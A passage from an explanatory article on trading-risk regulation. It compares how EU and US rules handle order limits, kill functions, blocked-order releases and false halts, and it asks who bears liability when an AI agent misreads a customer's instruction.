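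This imbalance lowers the cost threshold. In the earlier example, a false halt cost the firm $50,000, a missed fault cost it $950,000 and the threshold was 5%. If the firm expects each miss to bring an average of $1 million in fines as well, its threshold falls to 2.5%, and it will halt more sound algorithms. That may be what the public wants, since a faulty algorithm can harm other traders and the firm would otherwise ignore their losses. But the firm loses trades immediately and pays fines much later, which may be why Merrill's managers still set their limits so high.

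EU law is clearest about overrides. Risk managers must check each released order and a designated person must authorise it, so the firm knows who made the decision. The US rule has no equivalent procedure and leaves the details to the broker.

AI agents make all three questions harder to answer. If a customer tells an agent to "sell if the market looks bad", the agent might sell everything just before a recovery. The customer gave a vague instruction, the developer built a model that misinterpreted it, and the broker accepted the order. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee considers liability and compensation for consumers' agents unresolved. Firms will at least have to record which system began a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Under the FSB's draft, institutions and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. A regulator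 would then know whom to question, but this principle doesn't settle how the customer, the broker and the developer should divide the loss.

Outside regulated markets, it may not be obvious whom to sue. Neither the US rule nor the EU regulation was written for a lending protocol like Aave, which arranged on its own to compensate borrowers whose positions were wrongly liquidated.

### What the rules leave open

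The EU regulation is the more detailed of the two, and it still leaves most of the difficult choices to the firm.

| Subject | What the EU regulation fixes | What the firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Which limits must exist, and that they act before the order reaches the market | The numbers |
| Alerts | Five seconds from event to alert | What triggers an alert, and how many one person can handle |
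| Kill function | The power to cancel every open order | When to use it, and whether software may |
| Blocked orders | Who checks and who authorises a release | What counts as exceptional |
| Faulty systems | A plan for shutting down an algorithm and managing its open orders and positions | How bad the data must be before the system stops |

Neither the US rule nor the EU regulation sets an acceptable rate of false interventions. The closest EU law comes is an introductory paragraph in which the European Commission asks for surveillance systems "calibrated to minimise false positive and false negative alerts". This paragraph covers alerts about market abuse, which may arrive as late as the next day, not blocks or halts. Adjusting a threshold normally reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the paragraph gives no guidance on how many false alerts a firm should accept to catch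 one more case of abuse.

A legal maximum for false interventions would be easy to write but hard to apply, because regulators would have to specify which of the two rates it limits. The earlier example system would barely meet a 5% cap on the rate of false interventions in safe periods, but would far exceed the same cap on the share of interventions that are false, which is 73%.

Regulators could get more useful evidence from records that EU firms already have to create. When a firm releases an order under the exceptional procedure, its own risk staff have judged that the block should not stand. If a firm blocked 1,000 orders in a year and released 120 of them, at least 12% of its blocks were false by that standard. The true share is probably higher, because a trader whose sound order is blocked may find it quicker to split it into smaller orders than to ask for permission.
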